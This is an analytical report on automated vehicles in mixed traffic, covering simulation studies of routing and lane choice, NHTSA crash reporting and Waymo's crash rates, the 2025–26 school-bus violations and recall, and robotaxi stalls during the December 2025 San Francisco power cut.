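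Fleet operators may profit from making trips longer. Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski (2026), in *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient*, simulate operators whose income depends on how many drivers they sign up. One profitable strategy is to crowd a randomly chosen route each day. Independent drivers can no longer guess which route will be fast, so some join the fleet. The average trip becomes longer and less predictable. The strategy stopped being profitable when about half of an operator's reward depended on average travel time across the whole system. The model has only two identical routes and assumes that operators know how each driver feels about joining, so its results illustrate a possible incentive problem rather than predict what operators will do.

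### Lanes where both groups can gain

Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, report a more hopeful result for lane choice. They trained automated cars to increase their own speed and found that human drivers benefited too. They call this "collective rationality", meaning that drivers who each pursue their own interest leave neither group worse off than in ordinary mixed traffic.

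The idea comes from a model in which the two groups bargain over the width of the road. The model calculates how much of the road each group would need by itself to travel at the speed they would share if fully mixed. If people would need 55% and automated cars 35%, the remaining 10% is a surplus, and both groups can go faster by separating and dividing it.

The surplus exists because the researchers assume that automated cars can follow each other closely. In their simulation, an automated car keeps a gap of at least 1 second behind another automated car and 1.25 seconds behind a human-driven car, while people keep 1.5 seconds behind any car. If the two types alternate in a lane, the average gap is 1.375 seconds. If each type stays together, it is 1.25 seconds, or 9% less. The model predicts no surplus on a fully congested road, and the researchers left such traffic out of their tests.

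Chen and colleagues simulated a three-lane ring road one kilometre long, with 25%, 50% or 75% automated cars and four levels of traffic. The automated cars learned only when to change lanes. Their reward was their own speed minus a penalty for each lane change. After training, they changed lanes less than cars using the simulator's standard rules, and they gathered into lines. In one typical run, they mostly used the left and middle lanes while people moved to the right. The maximum flow rose by 90 to 130 vehicles an hour in each lane. Chen and colleagues fitted the bargaining model to the simulated speeds and estimate that people received 65% of the surplus and automated cars 35%.

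"Neither group worse off" slightly overstates the result. The researchers allowed average speeds to fall up to 4% below those without learned control, and some of the automated cars were slower within that limit. People were never more than 1% slower. The automated cars also had higher top speeds, so some of the benefit may come from separating fast cars from slow ones. People also changed lanes more often than before, and each lane change carries some risk. The study measured speed and flow, so its results don't show whether the new arrangement was safer.

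### Why people lose in one setting and gain in the other

Traffic as a whole improved both in Csömör and on the ring road, but the benefits were shared differently, probably mainly because they came from different sources. The cars' objectives don't explain the difference, because the selfish cars in Csömör and the cars on the ring road both optimized for their own fast travel.

In the route studies, automated cars differ from human drivers only in how they choose a route. An automated car on the fast road takes up as much room as a human driver would, so much of its gain is a loss to someone else. On the ring road, automated cars that line up together need less room, which leaves more for people. If they kept the same gaps as people, this benefit would disappear.

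The lane-change penalty may also have helped. It gave each car an individual incentive to stay in its lane, which made room for others to move. The route-choosing cars had no similar penalty.

People's ability to respond also matters. On the ring road, they could change lanes within seconds and change back if it didn't help. In the route studies, they had to choose based on past days, and their responses sometimes helped the fleet and sometimes pushed everyone into a worse pattern. The ring-road cars also shared one neural network, while each car in Csömör trained its own. Chen and colleagues note that cars from several manufacturers might behave differently, which they have not tested.

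### Evidence from real traffic

None of these learned policies appears to have controlled a real car. The closest evidence from real roads concerns human drivers. *Evidence and quantification of cooperation of driving agents in mixed traffic flow* (2024), an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, found collective rationality in mixed car and truck traffic, with cars receiving 81% of the surplus and trucks 19%. This supports the idea that two kinds of vehicle can sort themselves to mutual benefit, but it does not show that learning agents will do so.

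Jamróz and colleagues wrote in 2026 that automated cars still made up too little of the traffic in cities such as Los Angeles and Beijing to influence routing much. Their source dates from 2024, and fleets have grown since.

Psarou and colleagues argue that no simulator reproduces human route choice well enough to replace training on real streets, because real people change their plans, travel at different times and can choose among a vast number of routes. Such training could delay other road users. In the *URB* simulations of Ingolstadt, people's trips had taken 4.2 minutes and became 0.7 to 1.2 minutes longer while the automated cars were training.

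## Robotaxi crash reports

Large numbers of robotaxis already share roads with people, and operators in the United States must report many crashes to the federal government. These reports are the largest body of evidence on how automated cars fare in mixed traffic. Because they describe whole vehicles on ordinary streets rather than one policy under test, they show who hit whom much more clearly than why the crash happened.

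### What operators must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency responsible for vehicle safety, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021. The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025. A company named in the order must report a crash on a public road if its automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The deadline depends on the severity:

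- The company has five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle needs towing.
- It has until the 15th of the following month for other crashes that probably caused more than $1,000 of damage. The same deadline applies to cheaper crashes if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

An automated car counts as "involved" in a collision between two other vehicles if someone alleges that its braking or steering contributed, even if the car touched neither of them.

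Earlier versions of the order covered any property damage, and one company reported a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The 2025 version leaves out most minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it wanted to filter out many cases in which the automated vehicle was stationary, because reports of minor damage seldom help it find defects. That is a sensible reason, but researchers would also look to these minor crashes for signs that people misjudge when a robotaxi will stop.

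NHTSA also turned down requests to collect mileage and near misses. It says it designed the order to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. Without mileage, a rise in reports may only mean that a company is driving more. Because a crash requires a physical impact, the data also leave out robotaxis that block a road or illegally pass a school bus without hitting anyone. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give critics another chance to ask for more data.

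### Waymo's crash rates and the human benchmark

Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, which makes it possible to calculate crash rates. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

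| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

The percentages imply that Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers covering the same distance would have been in about 58. Because three is such a small count, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, allowing for chance in Waymo's count alone. The figure for all injuries is based on about 183 crashes, so its range is narrower, from 79% to 85%. Waymo does not give a separate rate for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

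The results have changed little as the mileage has grown. In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles. According to the company, it found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The figures are now 93% and 96%, with almost five times the mileage.

### Independent checks and disputed benchmarks

The best independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the crashes.

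Driverless Waymos had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

Despite this agreement, the two analyses differ widely on how often people crash. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. One reason is that Waymo assumes people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, which raises its benchmark by nearly half. Waymo also gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, including Oakland. Their benchmark is probably too low for a fleet that drove mostly in the city itself. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is lower than either benchmark,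 by 90% in its own analysis and 76% in theirs. Across all cities, removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would shrink its 82% reduction to about 74%.

Road types are harder to match. Both comparisons leave out freeways, so neither shows how safely robotaxis drive there. Crashes on slower roads should be milder whoever is driving, but even with freeways excluded, 48% of the Waymo crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

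Robotaxis also travel empty much of the time, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect by comparing driverless crashes from several companies with a national sample of crashes reported to police. Among crashes above a set severity, someone was hurt in 66% of those with human drivers and 28% of those with driverless cars. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars cannot explain all of Waymo's advantage, though, because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

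The 2025 change to the reporting rule may make the newest injury figures look slightly better than they should. Waymo writes that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, but the order's five-day rule covers an injury only if someone goes to hospital. If a driver bumps into a stopped robotaxi, does $500 of damage and goes home with a sore neck, the order no longer requires a report. If Waymo files only what the order requires, its figures have left out some crashes like this since June 2025, while its human benchmark has stayed the same. The figures for airbags and serious injuries are not affected.

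The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Teoh and colleagues note that a robotaxi that beats it is safer than the way people drive on average, but not necessarily "safe". Newer cars set a higher standard. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent models with driver-assistance features.

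The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people do on city streets is strong. It does not extend to other operators, because they publish little or no mileage data.

### Who hits whom

Robotaxis seldom run into the car in front. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) reports NHTSA's analysis of 1,493 crashes across all the reporting companies between July 2021 and June 2025. In 97% of the rear-end crashes, the other vehicle hit the automated one.

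When another vehicle rear-ended an automated car with no safety driver, the automated car was stopped in 78% of cases and slowing in 9%. In the other 13%, it was moving at a steady speed but more slowly than the vehicle behind. The stopped and slowing cases total about 220 crashes, just over a fifth of the 1,033 driverless crashes in the analysis. Other drivers also sideswiped stationary robotaxis or reversed into them. Driverless cars were stationary in 63% of all their crashes.

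Most of these crashes were minor. Teoh and colleagues judged that a person might have reported only 14% of the crashes in which the automated car was stopped, and 43% of those in which it was travelling at 11 to 44 mph. But the pattern holds for more serious crashes too. In Jang's sample of more serious crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers the ratio is one to one, since every ordinary rear-end crash has one car in each role.

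A lopsided ratio could mean that robotaxis rarely hit others, that others hit them unusually often, or both. Rates per mile help distinguish these explanations. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, but this figure is based on 13 crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher.

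Waymo's larger data set shows the same unevenness. The table gives the number of injury crashes through June 2026, by type.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% lower |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% lower |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% lower |
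| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% lower |

Front-to-rear crashes fell least and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The table does not show which car was in front, but a rough estimate is possible. An average driver is in front about half the time, and so would be hit from behind in about 85 of the 169 expected crashes. Waymo's cars would have been hit from behind in about 77 of their 88 crashes if the share was 87%, as in Teoh and colleagues' two-vehicle cases, or about 85 if it was NHTSA's 97%. So people may be running into the back of Waymo's cars almost as often as they run into each other, and most of the improvement would come from Waymo's cars rarely hitting the vehicle in front. The airbag data, which need no correction for unreported crashes, suggest a similar pattern, with Waymo's cars hit from behind in about 30 to 33 crashes, compared with 28 or 29 expected.

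### Human error or an unexpected stop

A driver who hits a robotaxi from behind is probably to blame in most cases. Someone who runs into a car waiting at a red light would have hit any car waiting there. If robotaxis regularly stopped in ways that surprised people, other drivers should hit them from behind more often than they hit ordinary cars, but neither Waymo's data nor Teoh and colleagues' study shows a clear excess.

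But an average can hide two opposite effects. A robotaxi may prevent some rear-end crashes by slowing early and smoothly, and cause others by braking for a harmless object such as a plastic bag. There is some direct evidence that the car in front helped to cause some crashes. Among 53 rear-end crashes that a person might have reported, Teoh and colleagues judged the automated car to be the main cause, or possibly the main cause, in seven. The automated car had hit the vehicle ahead in only three crashes, so in at least four the researchers suspected it when it was the car in front.

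Jang looked for signs of abrupt braking by checking how often robotaxis were stationary at the moment of a rear-end crash. They were stationary in 52% of these crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars, and Jang concludes that the data show no sign of a braking problem. But this test can't detect sudden braking, though it can detect cars that block the road while stopped. A car that brakes hard without warning may still be moving when the driver behind hits it, and robotaxis were moving in a larger share of these crashes than human-driven cars were.

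In other kinds of crash, robotaxis do seem to get in the way. Jang found that in sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, the robotaxi was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. When one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. Passenger pickups may be one reason. Wiacek found that the driverless car was picking up passengers in 24% of the sideswipes in which another vehicle hit it. Some robotaxis probably stop where people have to squeeze past. Others may have detected a vehicle drifting towards them and stopped before it arrived, which is good driving, but the data don't distinguish between the two cases.

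The companies' own descriptions are not enough to establish which vehicle hit the other. Jang used a language model to try to determine this from the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only seven, apparently because it adopted the company's framing. Jang therefore relied on the recorded contact points for the main result.

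The largest gap is crashes among other road users. Waymo says its comparison accounts for the danger of stopping unexpectedly because it counts any collision with the stopped car, but it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, since police data do not count untouched vehicles either. If a Waymo stops in a lane and two other cars collide while swerving round it, Waymo's crash rate does not change. NHTSA's order covers such a crash only if the company learns of it and someone alleges that the robotaxi contributed.

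Human error therefore probably explains most of the rear-end crashes. Unexpected stops by robotaxis probably explain a smaller share, which nobody can yet measure. Measuring it would require recordings of how hard each robotaxi braked and what it was braking for, along with similar recordings from human-driven cars on the same streets.

### Crashes between automated machines

Collisions between two automated vehicles would be the most direct evidence on whether machines can coordinate with each other, but there are hardly any. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes in April and May 2023 between cars from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. Two Waymos also touched at low speed on the dead-end street in San Francisco. The known example involving machines of different design is a December 2024 collision in Los Angeles between a Waymo and a delivery robot made by Serve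 Robotics. None of the analyses above describes a crash between robotaxis from different companies.

Robotaxis have had few chances to collide with each other, so the rarity of such crashes is not a sign that they coordinate well. In the areas and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo's driverless cars accounted for about one in every 4,400 miles driven. If the other vehicle in each crash were a random one from the same traffic, the expected number of crashes between two Waymos among the 64 Waymo crashes would be about 0.015. Robotaxis cluster in the same districts, but even if that made such meetings ten times as likely, the expected number would still be well below one. Fleets are much larger than in 2024, so crashes between robotaxis should become more common even if the cars get no worse at avoiding each other.

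The existing cases are too few, and described in too little detail, to show a clash of conventions. A sensor error can cause two cars running the same software to sideswipe each other, and a car can hit a delivery robot because it misclassified the robot. New cases may also be harder to spot because, since 2025, generally only one company has to report a crash that involves several companies.

### Why a crash report says little about learning

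Deployed robotaxis combine learned parts with hand-written ones, and the federal reports do not show which part made a decision. If a robotaxi brakes at a junction and the car behind hits it, a learned policy may have wrongly predicted who would go first, a fixed safety rule may have overridden a sound decision, or a sensor may have detected something that wasn't there. All three would be recorded as a rear-end crash with the automated vehicle slowing.

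Teoh and colleagues point out that the crash reports do not distinguish between remote workers who steer a car and those who only answer queries from its software. A person may therefore have influenced a decision that looks automated.

Software versions are also hard to trace. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lets companies ask the agency to keep the driving system's version and the crash description confidential. Waymo's published crash rates combine every version it has used. Outside researchers therefore cannot test whether crashes rise when two versions share the road. This is a concern because separately trained copies of a system can coordinate poorly in cooperative games.

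Waymo's low crash rate does not show that its cars have learned conventions that suit people, because much of the benefit could come from sensors that cover every direction, obeying the speed limit and never driving drunk. To find out what learning contributed, investigators would need the car's internal records of a crash or near miss. They could then rerun the same scene with the learned part replaced and see whether the outcome changed.

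## Robotaxis and stopped school buses

During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. None of the cars hit a child, so these incidents don't appear in the crash reports. The public knows about them mainly because someone in Atlanta filmed one on a phone and Austin's school district has cameras on its buses.

### Why every driver has to stop

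A stopped American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign from its left side. Passing a bus while the sign is out is illegal in all 50 states, according to an NHTSA statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. NHTSA adds that other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023. In Texas, drivers must remain stopped while the bus shows its signals, including oncoming drivers if the road is undivided.

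The rule spares children from having to judge the speed of each approaching car, but it works only if every driver follows it. Suppose five cars approach a bus and each driver independently stops 99% of the time. All five will stop in about 95% of cases. If one of the five is replaced by a car that stops only half the time, the figure drops to 48%, even though the other four still stop 99% of the time.

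When two cars with different conventions meet, either can often prevent a crash by braking. A child halfway across a road is much less able to make up for a driver's mistake. A car that stops and then moves off may be more dangerous than one that never slows, because the child may take the stop as a sign that it is safe to cross.

### From a video in Atlanta to a recall

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its entire left side. It passed near children who were getting off and then went past the extended stop arm. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said the bus was blocking a driveway its car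 was leaving, the lights and stop sign were not visible, and the car kept a safe distance from the children. Hidden signals could explain why the car set off, but it then drove along the side of the bus where the stop arm was extended.

NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened. They had happened in Austin, where school bus cameras had recorded 12 violations by late October and 19 by November 20. Atlanta's public schools recorded six.

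In an Austin video from November 14, a Waymo stopped while a student crossed in front of it, then accelerated before the student was out of the road. Waymo said that in the Austin incidents its cars had proceeded cautiously when nobody was in their path. That may be accurate, since the student had already cleared the car's lane, but the law does not let drivers proceed on that basis, because another child may follow or the first may turn back.

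Waymo told the Austin school district on November 5 that software updates were in place. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers, replied that five violations had happened since then and that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Those five violations are weak evidence that the updates failed, because Waymo installed them in stages until November 17 and the last of the five happened on November 14. Some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software.

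The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo by email whether it would pause operations and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Eight days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall.

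The company filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on December 10 and reported no collisions. Every car had already received the update, so the recall documented the fault but did not change the cars further.

### Waymo's explanation and the videos

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an interaction between a rule that makes a car move if it is holding up a priority vehicle, such as a bus, and the software that predicts what other road users intend to do. A software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed the prediction method. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to make room. The recall update stops the rule from taking priority over waiting for a bus with its signals on.

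The case shows that changing how a car predicts what others will do can alter its own behaviour in a situation the change was probably not meant to affect. It does not prove that a learned convention failed, because Waymo does not say whether either part was learned.

Koopman, who has worked on the safety of automated vehicles for about 30 years, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that this explanation doesn't match many of the videos, because some cars never visibly slowed down. He also points out that a bus with its signals on is not about to leave, so no car needs to get out of its way. NewsNation describes Waymos that drove past a bus's first stop arm, stopped abruptly beside the bus and then passed its second arm. That looks more like a car that recognised the signals too late.

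Waymo links 12 citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14. Austin had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven either had another cause or had not been traced to the fault. Koopman suspects a major shift to end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained system handles everything from sensing to steering, but presents this as speculation.

### Violations after the update

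At least six violations in Austin happened after November 17, when Waymo says every car had the new software. On December 1, a Waymo passed a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute, according to the district's account in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. FOX 7 Austin lists four more between December 11 and January 12, and another followed on January 14. That is about 0.7 a week, compared with the 1.5 a week the district had calculated for the autumn. Schools were closed for part of this period, so the real improvement was smaller than the difference between these rates.

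School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that in early December Waymo brought two cars to a district parking lot, where staff provided seven buses from different makers for four hours. Waymo said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that its engineers thought the cars might be misreading the signals, which is a different problem from the one in the recall.

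Waymo said in January that it was reviewing the data it had collected. It is not publicly known whether the recordings became training data or led to any change in the software. A four-hour session in a parking lot can show how the lights look on different buses, but not how a car behaves with traffic in several lanes and children running late. The district's transportation director said two or three more violations followed the session.

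Human error caused the best-documented of the later incidents, which the National Transportation Safety Board describes in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on a street with two lanes in each direction. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who answer queries from driverless cars. An agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car waiting behind the Waymo followed.

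The software had stopped correctly and sent the right query to a remote agent, so better recognition would have helped only if it had made the query unnecessary. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent more than a month before this incident, NHTSA had already asked Waymo about the role of remote staff. It is not known how many of the other violations involved a remote agent.

### Whether people do better

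Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, four of them before the Waymo did. Human drivers commit far more of these violations than Waymo's vehicles do. By January, Austin's schools had issued more than 7,000 tickets for passing stopped buses, 24 of them to Waymo.

Koopman compares rates instead. Waymo had 24 violations with about 200 cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, compared with roughly one per 100 for human drivers. This comparison overstates the difference because a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day. NHTSA's estimates of 2,000 vehicles and two million miles a week imply that each car drives about 1,000 miles a week, perhaps four or five times as far as a typical private car. Adjusting for mileage reduces the twelvefold difference to about threefold, which still does not support Waymo's claim to be better than people. A fair test would count violations per stopped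 bus encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered one, but no figure appears to be public.

The district's police also said that about 98% of drivers who got a ticket in the first semester did not get a second. In The Texas Tribune (2026), their assistant chief, Travis Pickford, contrasted these drivers with Waymo's cars, saying "The Waymos were not learning". By then the district had issued the company 25 tickets. The 98% figure is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because if only about 1% of local cars get such a ticket, most drivers would avoid a second one within a semester even if they had learned nothing from the first.

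Pickford's complaint about the fleet is stronger. Waymo paid each ticket on time, so it knew about the violations, and they continued.

### The recall query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether an earlier recall worked. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* that the query covers 2,895 vehicles, about three quarters of those Waymo owns. NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency has not yet established what caused the incidents.

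Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is confidential, which makes it hard to interpret the claim that most came after the update. In Austin, 19 of the 25 known violations came before the update was complete. NHTSA must therefore have counted many later incidents from other places, later ones in Austin that led to no ticket, or only some of Austin's early ones. Its summary lists only eight Austin citations.

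Even if most of the incidents came after the update, the cars could have been passing stopped buses less often than before. Most of the fleet ran the faulty release for only about two months, while NHTSA may have counted later incidents over a much longer period.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. If Austin's winter rate had continued through the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November, the district would have issued about 14 more tickets. Receiving none would be good evidence of a real improvement there. But a citation requires a camera or a witness, and school buses in many places where Waymo operates may not have cameras. Waymo's statement also doesn't specify what changed. The query could lead to another recall, but opening it doesn't establish that the first recall failed.

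### Closed construction zones

A second recall also involved temporary restrictions on roads that a car's map shows as open. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported in June that several Waymos had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. According to NHTSA, the software could let a car enter a closed freeway zone and continue at speed. Workers behind a closure depend on drivers to respect it, much as children depend on drivers to stop for a school bus.

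This time, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it was still developing a remedy. That protects workers even if the engineers have not fully understood the fault. A similar restriction in Austin would have taken the cars off the road for about eight hours each school day, including both rush hours, and Waymo believed that it had already fixed the problem. Koopman suggests narrower options, such as avoiding scheduled bus stops when buses are due, or treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading children.

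### One update for the whole fleet

A traffic ticket corrects at most one driver, while Waymo's update reached 3,067 cars in 12 days. Faults spread the same way. By Waymo's own account, the August release gave most of the fleet a dangerous habit that no earlier version had shown. An incomplete repair also leaves the same gap in every car, and the school bus violations seem to have needed several different repairs:

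| What went wrong | Evidence | What a repair would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| The car waited, then moved out of the bus's way | Waymo's recall filing | Which rule takes priority |
| The car stopped late or not at all | Videos from Austin | How early it recognises a bus and its signals |
| The car approached from the side and could not see the signals | Waymo's account of Atlanta | What it assumes about any stopped school bus |
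| A remote agent gave the wrong answer | Austin, January 12 | What remote staff can see and may decide |

The recall filing describes a specific repair only for the first of these, although it mentions other improvements around school buses.

Testing whether a repair generalises takes many varied encounters. To show with 95% confidence that its cars pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation, far more than it could stage in an afternoon. Simulation can supply that many, but only for situations engineers think to include. The original fault came from a change to how the cars predict other road users, so Waymo should test every release with school buses, even one not meant to change how the cars respond to them.

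## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions, some of them in the middle, and answers from remote agents came too late for many of them. By evening the cars had held up an ambulance, fire crews and buses, and Waymo suspended its service.

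This was a correlated failure, in which many vehicles fail at the same time because they share software, staff or another dependency. In San Francisco, the cars all relied on the same limited number of people to respond to their requests.

### From the fire to the suspension

Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Waymo (2026) wrote in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services, that 829 of them spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The timeline below combines that filing with the utility's account, as reported by Smart Cities Dive, and the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which include the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

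| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic signals are already out |
| 1:09 p.m. | The main outage begins; it peaks about two hours later |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests from the cars to remote staff surge |
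| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking a fire crew; ten minutes later, one is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives most reports of trouble with automated vehicles |

Suspending the service stopped new rides, but the cars were still on the streets, and any that drove back to a depot had to cross more junctions with no working traffic lights. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back in groups. The service reopened on Sunday afternoon, except where the power was still out.

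Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. The car at the substation may have stopped because of the fire engines, so it doesn't disprove this. But city dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline for emergency services at roughly 3 p.m., two hours before the surge Waymo describes. By 8 p.m. they had made 31 calls. The calls lasted five minutes on average and 53 minutes at most, mostly on hold.

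The city counted 42 incidents with automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked the city's public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes the true numbers were much higher because its staff were too busy to record everything. It also concedes that the harm from the robotaxis is hard to separate from that of the power cut itself, which also jammed roads full of human drivers.

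The most quoted figure comes from Waymo's log of 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office, both misreport this as about 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is more than Waymo had in the city. The figure is an average of 1.9 stops for each of the 829 cars, and it includes stops in ordinary traffic jams. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, at least 63, someone had to retrieve the car.

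The high percentage does not measure how long the cars blocked the roads, because a car that waited two minutes counts the same as one that waited forty if both then drove away. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

### Why the cars waited

Waymo gave its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the power cut. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The staff do not steer the car, but it stays where it is until they reply. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, requests came faster than staff could answer them.

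The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, the cars would have crossed more than three quarters of those signals without a two-minute wait. So they could mostly drive through dark signals. In the junction studies' simulated blackout, robot vehicles kept traffic moving, but they never had to ask a person for permission.

Waymo does not explain what made a car unsure, or whether a learned part of its software decided when to ask for help. Drivers at a four-way stop have to agree on who arrived first, which is probably harder when the streets are jammed and people are impatient. Some experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Koopman told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He said the company could not help so many cars at once,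 and Waymo's later account supports his view.

### A queue with invented numbers

Waymo's filing does not give the number of requests the cars sent that evening or how quickly staff answered them, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 cars together normally send 100 requests an hour and staff can answer 300. If each car needs help independently of the others, the hourly total will have a standard deviation of about 10, the square root of 100. A total of 300 would be 20 standard deviations above the average, so the company would seem to have far more staff than it would ever need.

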